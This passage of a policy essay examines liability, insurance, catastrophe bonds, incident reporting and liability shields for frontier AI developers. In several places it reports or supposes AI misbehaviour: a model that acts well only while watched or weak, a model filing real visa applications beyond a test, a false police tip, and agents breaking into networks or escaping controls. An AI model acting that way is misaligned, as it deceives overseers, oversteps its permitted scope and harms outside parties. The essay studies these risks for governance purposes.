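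Small disagreements about these chances would greatly change the award. If one expert puts both at 1%, the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% and the award in the example is $100 billion. If another puts both at 0.1%, the award is $1 billion. Weil told AXRP that juries don't need to be accurate in each case, as long as their errors average out. That is true only if the developer can pay each award in full. Suppose nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $1 trillion. The average award is the correct $100 billion, but a developer with $212 billion would pay an average of only $21 billion.

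Trout doubts that such an unpredictable penalty would show developers what to fix, and suspects they would consider good lawyers a safer investment than better safeguards. Still, in a punitive damages trial, experts would argue publicly about how dangerous a particular model was, which outsiders rarely get to see. The trial would come too late to help anyone decide whether to believe the developer's original certificate, but it could affect how much they trusted the next one.

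### The nuclear model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage companies to build nuclear plants by limiting what they could owe after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes where the money would now come from:

- The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
- If that isn't enough, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion altogether.
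- If a court finds that claims may exceed both amounts, each owner can owe up to 5% more, which adds about $750 million.

The total is about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress has committed itself only to consider whether victims need further relief.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island tested the first layer of insurance. Insurers had $140 million available, gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Nuclear cover is now cheap. The average premium for a single-reactor site in 2025 was $1.1 million, or about 0.2% of the coverage limit, compared with the 6–10% that insurers mentioned to Trout for AI catastrophes.

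The second layer does less to reward safety. As the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, the scheme divides the excess damage equally among the reactors, so a well-run plant owes as much as a badly run one. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that the government once charged for indemnifying nuclear operators. The fees were based on a plant's maximum power output, so once the owner had chosen the plant's size, being more careful did not lower them.

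*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making frontier AI developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to insure that liability. The law might define these events by their cost, the type of technical failure, or whether they involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction.

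Deciding which events qualify would be harder for AI than for reactors. Instruments can usually show whether radiation has escaped from a plant, but if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and did little damage, a court would have to decide whether the agent could easily have done much more.

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear any loss above it. The subsidy could be large. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including decommissioning the plant, at more than 20 trillion yen, several times the American cap.

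Trout replies that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above that level, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off than they are now. With no cap, a developer with $212 billion to lose would expect to pay $21.2 million for the earlier example's risk of a $10 trillion loss. A $200 billion cap would reduce that to $20 million, a very small saving. In 2024, Trout suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would be pointless. At the time, $200 billion was far more than a start-up such as Anthropic could have paid, but the cap would have to be considerably higher to stay well above the richest developers' assets today.

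Trout also argues that raising the cap further would probably make developers less active but not more careful. This isn't a strong argument for the cap, because developing less is the right response if a model's risks exceed its benefits. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would instead make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their frontier models and bar them from arguing that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. That would remove the legal subsidy but wouldn't give a bankrupt developer more money to pay victims.

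### Making rivals pay

The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar scheme for AI, which Friedman calls shared residual liability. As Friedman explains in Lawfare, if a frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, all the others would have to cover the excess, each in proportion to its own risk.

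Suppose five equally risky developers have $200 billion each, and one of them causes $600 billion of harm. It pays its whole $200 billion, and each of the others pays $100 billion. A 1% chance of that accident costs each rival an expected $1 billion, so each has a good reason to find out what the first developer is doing. The developer that causes the accident still loses everything, so it has as much reason to be careful as before. In a mutual, by contrast, the other members would pay most of its losses from the start.

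Rivals might also make good judges of a safety claim. They understand the technology, and under this rule they would lose money if they wrongly accepted the claim. But a rival might exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor's product, or keep quiet about a weakness that its own models share. Outsiders would learn most from a rival that endorsed a competitor's certificate after a real inspection, since it would be helping a competitor and risking its own money.

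The nuclear industry's record is discouraging. Trout notes that Congress added the shared second layer of coverage to Price-Anderson in 1975, but reactor owners didn't set up effective self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. A possible future bill may have been too remote to change what they did. Each owner could also leave inspections to the others. AI developers would be tempted to do the same, and they would have to protect their trade secrets and avoid breaking antitrust law.

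Sharing the loss could also bankrupt a careful developer because of a careless one, which might discourage careful newcomers from entering the industry. The five developers in the example have $1 trillion between them, a sixteenth of the estimated cost of COVID-19. They might have even less after a catastrophe, because investors and customers would probably abandon the whole industry.

### Catastrophe bonds

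Insurers often pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) suggest doing the same for AI.

To issue a catastrophe bond, a developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a specified disaster happened, the money would help pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond expired. Because the money is set aside from the start, payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

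Reti and Weil guess that investors might expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and would want four to six times that on top because the risk is so uncertain, so the bonds' coupon would be 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could initially provide $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to $3–5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory. A $5 billion payout would cover 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

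The bonds might be more useful as a source of information. An insurer's premium is usually private, but investors could trade these bonds at public prices. If a bond paid 12%, and outsiders knew that investors wanted five to seven times their expected loss, they could infer that investors expected to lose between 1.7% and 2.4% a year. The multiple would be uncertain in practice, but outsiders could also compare two developers' bonds. If the terms were the same, general ignorance about AI should raise both yields, so a large difference would suggest that investors considered one developer more dangerous.

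Each developer's coupon would also depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, based on independent assessments of the developer's safety practices. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating. But Weil also uses the credit-rating agencies as a warning against licensed verifiers, and the same warning would apply to the index if developers chose and paid the people who compiled it. Investors who thought a score was too generous could at least show it by refusing to pay full price for the bond.

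The terms would also have to say exactly what counts as a disaster. Reti and Weil describe three possible triggers:

- **A court judgment** against the developer is accurate, but victims might wait years for it.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment. But it may not match the harm people actually suffer.
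- **Total losses across the industry** avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

Unlike most hurricanes, an AI catastrophe might crash the stock market. Investors in catastrophe bonds would then lose their bond money just as their technology shares collapsed, so they might demand a higher return or not buy the bonds at all. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they disliked the timing of the losses or couldn't estimate the risk. The price would also leave out the risk of extinction, because no investor would survive to bear the loss.

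### Government as insurer of last resort

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the federal government share very large losses. Under its current terms, each insurer pays a deductible based on its size, and the government pays 80% of the losses above that. An insurer with a $1 billion deductible and $6 billion of claims would pay $2 billion, and the government $4 billion. The scheme doesn't cover losses above $100 billion a year, a limit that, according to Weil, Congress could set differently for other dangers.

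The programme remains popular in Congress. The House voted in June to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed a seven-year extension in September, but the two versions differ on key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

A similar backstop might persuade insurers to cover AI risks they now refuse. But the government charges insurers nothing in advance for terrorism protection, though it can recover some of its costs later through surcharges on policyholders. If it did the same for AI, a developer's premium would not reflect most of the risk the government had taken on. The insurer would also have less reason to inspect the developer, because it would bear only a fifth of any loss above its deductible.

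Trout argues that governments already insure catastrophes without acknowledging it, because they can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let an essential industry collapse. Developers who expect a rescue may take less care, which Trout calls charity hazard. The size of this effect is uncertain. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on public emergency services, but the government seems to have recovered much of the cost. Since a government will probably end up paying for a catastrophe anyway, it might as well charge for the risk beforehand.

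Trout would therefore charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the risk. For a model with a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the fee would be $1 billion. Unlike punitive damages, the fee would be due even if no near miss happened. The developer would save $500 million by halving the risk but nothing by hiding the warning signs, provided whoever estimated the risk could tell the difference. The fee could even apply to the risk of extinction, because the developer would pay it before any catastrophe, though it would then work as a tax on risk rather than as insurance.

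The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers' own, about how likely it is. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. Experts earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. For example, if the experts predict on average that 20% will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but 30% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus.

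This rewards honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others do. So an expert who privately considers a model dangerous should expect that opinion to be more common than the other experts predicted.

A developer would still save money by understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when calculating its own fee. It would then have some reason to report its rivals' risks honestly, or even to exaggerate them. Trout would therefore fill most of the panel with independent experts and fine anyone who colluded.

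If the government published the survey, outsiders could compare its results with a developer's own "low" rating, and developers wouldn't have to reveal the evidence behind their answers. But the method rewards honest opinions even when they are wrong, so if most experts underestimated the risk, the fee would be too low. The survey also asks mainly about models trained with a given amount of computing, and most experts would know little about one developer's safeguards. Fees based largely on computing would repeat the mistake that Trout criticises in the nuclear fees, because a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by making its model safer.

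Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, which developers underfund because their rivals benefit from it too. The government would add the most money to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would have $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no government money.

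### Would precautions against smaller losses be enough?

Weil thinks compulsory insurance would be worthwhile even if nobody solved these problems, because precautions against ordinary and extreme losses overlap. Weil's example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which involved weakened safeguards and a failure to contain the models. An insurer that had to pay for such break-ins would want stronger containment and closer monitoring. Both would also make it harder for a model to sabotage a power grid or copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control.

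This argument is convincing for dangerous agents that cause trouble before they cause a catastrophe. But insurers will demand only the precautions that save them enough money. Suppose a developer's models cause an expected $100 million a year of insurable losses and $1 billion of catastrophic ones. A $30 million containment programme that halved both would save the insurer $50 million, so the insurer would probably insist on it. If a further $100 million programme halved both again, it would prevent $275 million of expected harm, but only $25 million of that would be insurable. The insurer wouldn't require this second programme, so someone else would have to.

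The overlap is even smaller for some kinds of misuse. Containing agents does little to stop a person from asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. Preventing that requires filters, and an insurer wouldn't learn their value from ordinary claims. An insurer looking only at claims might never have noticed that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors' chats.

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) names other dangers that lawsuits can't easily address. Election interference and misinformation seldom give anyone a strong legal claim. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Foreign developers may have no assets that a court could seize, though treaties could require countries to enforce one another's judgments.

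Weil also concedes that liability would fail against uninsurable dangers that give no warning. The clearest case is a model that behaves well while it is weak or being watched, and pursues other aims only once it has a good chance of success. Before then, it would cause no smaller losses for an insurer to pay for or near misses for a court to punish. Insurance might even increase this danger. If a developer could lower its premium by reducing visible incidents, it might train its models in ways that taught them to avoid getting caught.

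## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers less candid?

If a dangerous model causes no small accidents first, outsiders have to rely on its developer's own tests and monitoring. Liability could make that evidence harder to get. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Test results, incident reports and staff messages can become evidence of what a developer knew before someone got hurt. The developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to limit what staff write down, investigate and share.

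A candid incident report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as they help people trying to prevent the next incident.

Suppose an AI agent has done $100 million of damage and the victims have a 30% chance of winning in court. A frank written analysis would raise that chance to 60%, adding $30 million to the developer's expected payout. It would also prevent another accident, saving the developer $10 million and other people $80 million. A lawyer who cared only about the company's money would advise against writing the analysis, even though it would prevent $90 million of harm.

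A note from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, argues that the companies best able to understand these failures are the most reluctant to document them. Many collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the words "harm" or "incident".

### How lawyers changed the investigation of data breaches

The best evidence that the threat of lawsuits makes companies less candid comes from companies that had suffered cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

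Two legal protections explain what they found. Attorney-client privilege keeps a client's requests for legal advice confidential, and it can extend to a consultant whom the lawyers hire to help them give that advice. Work-product immunity protects material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Companies therefore often let outside lawyers run the technical investigation after a breach. CrowdStrike, a security firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

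Courts often reject these claims of confidentiality. In *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, Greenwald (2025) counts twelve disputes since 2015. The court made the company hand over its consultants' material in nine of them. The companies that won had run two separate investigations, one to support their lawyers and one to find and repair the breach. Twelve disputes are too few to show how often privilege fails, but a cautious lawyer would hardly rely on it.

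A company that may be sued is safer if it has little to hand over. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told cybersecurity investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the client, and chose investigators who knew little about the client's networks. Lawyers also kept the findings from most of the client's staff and frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. Increasingly, they told investigators not to write a final report at all.

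A company that investigates this way learns less about how to prevent the next breach, and so does everyone else. This also helps explain why cyber insurers often didn't know which defences worked, even after paying many claims.

In *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues studied the same subject using 69 expert interviews, data on commercial relationships and a workshop to check their conclusions. The two teams overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Interviews are good evidence that lawyers do these things and of the reasons they give, but weaker evidence of how often they do them. They also can't establish that companies without written reports suffered more breaches later. Schwarcz and colleagues mention a more cynical explanation, that the emphasis on confidentiality keeps lawyers in charge of a lucrative business. If so, reducing liability might change less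 than expected.

AI developers may be more open than these companies, because they need to understand their models' failures to improve their products. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model could not load a practice copy of a US government form during a test. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

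But admitting to such an incident carries little legal risk, because hardly anyone suffered a loss that a court would compensate. The admission is therefore weak evidence of how candid a developer would be about an accident that had killed people. Developers might also become less open if lawmakers adopted the stronger liability rules that Weil wants.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

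The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report their errors. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details. The FAA generally waives its penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless there was a crime or an accident. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

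The FAA waives only its own penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue the airline. The scheme therefore encourages candour without reducing anyone's compensation. The number of reports is good evidence that people will admit mistakes under these terms. It is harder to tell how much safer the reports made flying, because aircraft and training improved at the same time.

Pilots also have a personal reason to report problems, since a confusing chart could kill them too, and AI developers mostly lack such a reason. It is also easier to keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands than one frontier developer among a handful. An AI reporting scheme might work better if it accepted confidential reports from individual employees, of whom there are thousands.

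*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers, among other choices, whether a regulator or another agency should run the reporting system. The FAA's experience suggests that another agency should, at least for voluntary reports.

### What lawsuits bring into the open

Discovery can also expose documents that a company would never publish. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its original nonprofit structure, and in October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. In 2023, Sutskever had written the company's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing chief executive Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

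People deciding whether to believe OpenAI's safety claims have good reason to want to know whether its chief scientist thought its chief executive was honest. The memo wasn't a safety test, though, and one colleague's accusation doesn't prove that Altman lied.

The testimony became public about two years after Sutskever wrote the memo, too late for anyone deciding whether to rely on a new model. Many lawsuits reveal less, because the parties settle before trial or the judge lets a company keep documents sealed. Discovery also works best when staff didn't expect it, because people who know that a plaintiff may read their messages are likely to write fewer.

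### When it pays not to know

Under negligence, a developer that knew about a flaw and released its model anyway is more likely to lose in court and may owe punitive damages. This can give developers a reason to avoid safety tests that might reveal flaws.

Suppose a new agent has a 10% chance of having a certain flaw. A flawed agent has a 20% chance of causing $500 million of harm. A $1 million test would reliably find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $40 million. If the developer doesn't test, it has no record of the flaw, and the victims win a negligence suit only 20% of the time. Victims always win under strict liability.

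| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost of testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5 million |

Testing prevents $10 million of expected harm for $5 million, but the developer does it only under strict liability.

Courts can also hold a company responsible for what it should have known. In the example, the developer would test even under a negligence rule if skipping the test gave victims more than a 50% chance of winning. Skipping a test that every other developer runs could easily give victims that chance, but skipping a new method of looking for hidden misalignment is much less likely to.

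Strict liability gives developers a reason to find and fix flaws, since it removes much of the advantage of not knowing about them. But it doesn't reward developers for disclosing those flaws, and they keep most of the advantage of secrecy. Victims still have to prove causation, often from the developer's own logs, and punitive damages would still usually depend on what the developer knew.

### What Washington asked for in autumn 2026

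After Anthropic disclosed misbehaviour by its own models, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately. According to Eastland, it added that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

It matters whether "immediately" is counted from when an incident happens or from when the company detects it. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police complained of a delay of about two months. If the count starts at detection, a company that monitors its models less closely will have less to disclose. If it starts when the incident happens, a company that finds an incident by searching its old logs is already late, which might discourage it from searching.

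A few days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. It covers near misses and cases where an agent breaks out of its operator's controls without anyone telling it to, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It recommends tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and a report after each incident, although breach lawyers have been telling investigators not to write such reports.

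In November, the task force sought to reduce the penalties for companies that come forward. It advised federal agencies to show "regulatory flexibility" for a year or more if a company chose, in good faith, to tell them about security flaws or cyber incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a CSIS newsletter.

Accounts differ on which companies the relief would cover. CSIS describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), describes options to help critical infrastructure operators come forward, and treats reporting standards for AI developers as separate work. But Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* presents the advice as relief for AI companies. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis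 veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, extends the relief to AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

The narrower reading is more likely, because Reuters was working from the administration's own statement and Emergent is a software vendor. On that reading, a bank that reported a break-in by a rogue agent could expect leniency, but the agent's developer could not.

None of these accounts mentions relief from private lawsuits. An agency can decide not to bring its own cases, but it can't cancel a victim's claim under state tort law by advising leniency. A company could therefore report an incident, avoid a fine, and later have that report used against it in court. The advice preserves victims' right to compensation, but it does little to encourage candour when a company mainly fears a large damages award.

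The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. But it mainly helps companies defending themselves against attacks, and Reuters reported that it was due to expire in December.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach qualified under any of them. California officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A lower threshold would cover such breaches, but it wouldn't get companies to report incidents they have avoided finding.

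### Rules that protect candour and still compensate victims

The most promising approach is to protect a company's analysis of an incident but not the underlying facts. Schwarcz and colleagues would make the investigation confidential whether or not lawyers ran it, and in return require the company to disclose specific forensic evidence. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) explains that the protection would cover internal communications about the response, but not security measures in place before the incident. The company couldn't waive it, so it could show the analysis to an insurer or regulator without losing the protection.

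Congress adopted a similar rule in 2022 for mandatory reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs can't use these reports, or drafts a company prepared solely for them, as evidence, but they can still demand the company's other records. Congress could add the same rule to a bill such as Rep. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

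After a break-in by an AI agent, victims could then obtain the agent's logs and the developer's earlier test results, but not the engineers' explanation of what went wrong. Some cases would be harder to win, since victims would have to pay their own experts to work out what happened. To make up for that, the law could require developers to keep detailed logs and let courts presume that the model caused the harm if the logs are missing, so that keeping poor records would increase a developer's liability.

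Plaintiffs should still be able to obtain pre-release test results through discovery, because those results are the evidence behind the developer's self-certification. If they were confidential, a developer could publish a "low" rating and hide contrary results even from a court. Some developers would respond to this rule by testing less, so it works better alongside strict liability or a legal duty to run certain tests.

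Some proposals would go further and excuse a cooperative developer from liability itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the "carrot" in *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) and notes that in principle immunity encourages companies to be fully open. But victims would lose their compensation, and pilots report their mistakes in large numbers even though they have no such immunity.

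Protected reports would make self-certification more credible only if outsiders could learn something from them. The receiving agency would need to publish at least a short factual account of each incident that names the model involved. This would embarrass the developer and might alert victims who didn't know that an AI system had harmed them. Some of them would then sue, so even a well-designed rule would still leave developers some reason to keep quiet.

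## Do liability shields for compliant developers help or hurt credibility?

Some lawmakers would go further than protecting incident reports and offer developers a liability shield, or safe harbor, which reduces a developer's liability if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an audit or publishing its test results. Supporters hope shields will persuade developers to let experts check their safety claims. But a shield also reduces what a developer loses if a claim is wrong, and that potential loss might have made the claim credible.

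Shields vary a great deal in strength.

| Type | What changes in court | What the developer can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The claim fails once the developer shows that it met the conditions | Usually only damages for deliberate or reckless harm |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that the developer was careful until victims produce evidence that it wasn't | Full damages, but in fewer cases |
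| Compliance as evidence | The jury hears that the developer complied and decides how much this matters | Full damages, in slightly fewer cases |
| Damage cap | Victims can win but can't collect more than a fixed sum | Damages up to the cap |
| Federal pre-emption | State-law claims fail where federal law overrides them | Federal penalties, and any claims that federal law leaves alone |

In most negligence cases, American courts already treat compliance with safety rules as evidence that a company took reasonable care. The jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more.

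The value of a presumption of care depends on how much evidence victims need to overcome it. Victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that disappears once they produce some evidence changes very little. A presumption that only overwhelming evidence can overcome is close to immunity. Under strict liability, the presumption doesn't help, because the developer has to pay however careful it was.

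### California dropped its shield

The version of SB 813 that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in early 2025 would have given developers of certified AI models something close to full immunity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have licensed private certifiers for three years at a time, and the certifiers would have competed for developers' business. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the victim could have won damages only by proving intentional misconduct.

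The shield also protected businesses that used a certified model. The committee imagined a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could win nothing from the company or the developer. The committee pointed out that such a company would do better not to look for problems, because then nobody could show it had caused harm on purpose.

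The certifiers would have faced little supervision. They would have audited their own independence and written their own plans, which the attorney general could accept or reject but not change. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's licence after a certified model caused significant harm, but this would be too late for the people the model had hurt. Several consumer and child-advocacy groups noted that a developer would keep its immunity even while the certifier was withdrawing its certificate.

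McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could overcome by introducing admissible evidence against it. That presumption would have added little to ordinary negligence law. The bill still did not get past committee that year, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). Industry groups had opposed the original version too, despite its near-total immunity, partly because it left terms such as "heightened care" undefined and kept companies out of the certifying bodies.

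The bill returned in 2026 without a shield, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and doesn't require any developer to hire one. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

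In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts would have treated an audit in roughly the same way without this clause. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued against the original shield on similar grounds, saying that a company could already use its compliance with good standards to show that it had been careful. The clause also covers only the fact that an audit took place, not its result. A developer could therefore cite an audit in which it did badly, although the victims would surely ask for the auditor's findings.

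Outsiders may learn less from these audits than the name "verification" suggests. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any model. The audits the law defines examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a company with excellent controls could still have a model with a hidden flaw.

### Connecticut's pilot programme

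Connecticut offers developers a modest legal benefit. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. A later bill replaced this part of the law with "substantially similar" provisions, and the pilot will now run from October 2027 to March 2031 (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026).

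If someone sues over an injury or property damage from a verified model, the developer can use the verification as evidence, but only if the IVO checked for that kind of harm. Under the original terms, the developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly or worse, misled the IVO about something important, or didn't make a correction that the IVO required. It can't use the verification against the state. The original terms don't specify who pays the IVOs. Weil expects developers to choose and pay them, which creates the pressure towards leniency that Weil criticises in private certification generally.

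The application rules could do more for credibility than the evidence rule. An IVO has to define an acceptable level of each risk, with a measure and a numerical target. It might, for example, verify that an agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than one task in 10,000. Outsiders could understand that claim and perhaps test it, which they can't easily do with a rating of "low". If a verified model caused that kind of harm because the IVO's methods were deficient, the department could withdraw the IVO's approval. The IVO would therefore have something to lose, though much less than an insurer that had to pay for the damage.

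### Immunity in return for published documents

Two other bills would have protected developers without involving a certifier. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covers AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. A developer would be immune from civil liability for errors that harmed a professional's client if it had published the tool's design specifications and a model card (a summary of how it trained and tested the model) and warned professionals about known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. It would lose its immunity for recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud.

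Granting developers immunity in exchange for disclosure would give outsiders useful information. Professionals who use the tool would still be liable to their clients, so they would have a reason to read the disclosures. But the immunity would reward disclosure whether or not the tool is safe. A developer could truthfully publish a long list of dangerous failures, sell the tool anyway and owe clients nothing. Reading the disclosures also wouldn't reveal a flaw that the developer had missed.

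Illinois's SB 3444, from 2026, would have applied a similar bargain to catastrophes. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier developer would have owed nothing for such a disaster if it had published its safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused it intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

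SB 3444 would have been especially bad for the credibility of self-certification, because publishing a safety report would have helped a developer earn immunity for the disasters the report discussed. A developer that privately feared a catastrophe would have had even more reason to publish one.

The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year and publish summaries of their findings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes these requirements and mentions no liability shield in return. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315.

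### The federal bills and pre-emption

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House introduced in July 2026, would also make audits compulsory. According to BillTrack50, very large developers would need continuing assessments by licensed IVOs, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An earlier draft required each large developer to hire its own IVO, making the developer the IVO's client. Weil's account of the FRONTIER Act describes audits and reports to federal officials but no immunity for developers that pass. Because the audits would be compulsory, the law wouldn't need to offer immunity to attract volunteers. The House referred the bill to its committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

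The bill could still affect lawsuits through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. According to BillTrack50, it would override state laws that give developers new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but leave states' consumer protection powers in place. The June draft went further and would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

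The June wording would probably have allowed ordinary negligence suits, because negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI. It probably would have blocked a state law making frontier developers strictly liable, as Weil wants. The July bill looks safer for victims, but courts sometimes treat a jury's verdict as a legal duty, because it establishes what the company should have done. A verdict that a developer should have commissioned more audits might then conflict with federal law. Congress could prevent this argument by stating explicitly that injured people can still sue.

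Pre-emption is the least informative kind of protection because it doesn't normally depend on how safe a developer is. Careless and careful developers would escape the same state claims, so knowing that a developer was protected could tell outsiders nothing about its safety.

### The case for a shield

In 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed letting developers submit voluntarily to a licensed private body in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Weil notes that Ball compares this with bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, has turned a version of the idea into model legislation.

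Supporters think experts would set better standards than juries. A jury has no technical training, hears about one accident years after it happened, and may reach a different answer from a jury in the next state. A private verifier could examine a model before its release, apply the same tests to every developer, and update those tests as the technology changed. Legislators can't easily do this, because they understand the models less well than developers do and the rules they write soon go out of date.

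A shield for certified developers would also remove much of their uncertainty about how much care the law requires. Under negligence, a company that takes slightly too little care may owe the full damages, while one that takes slightly more owes nothing. The economist John Calfee and the legal scholar Richard Craswell showed in 1984 that companies unsure how much care is required may take too much, to be certain of avoiding liability. An AI developer might, for example, withhold a medical model whose benefits clearly exceed its risks.

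A more practical concern is that even a developer that wanted an outside opinion might not hire an IVO, because doing so costs money and creates more evidence that victims could use in court. Fathom says the help Connecticut offers in court creates "a meaningful market incentive for voluntary participation".

A good verifier might also catch developers' honest mistakes, which the threat of damages does little to prevent.

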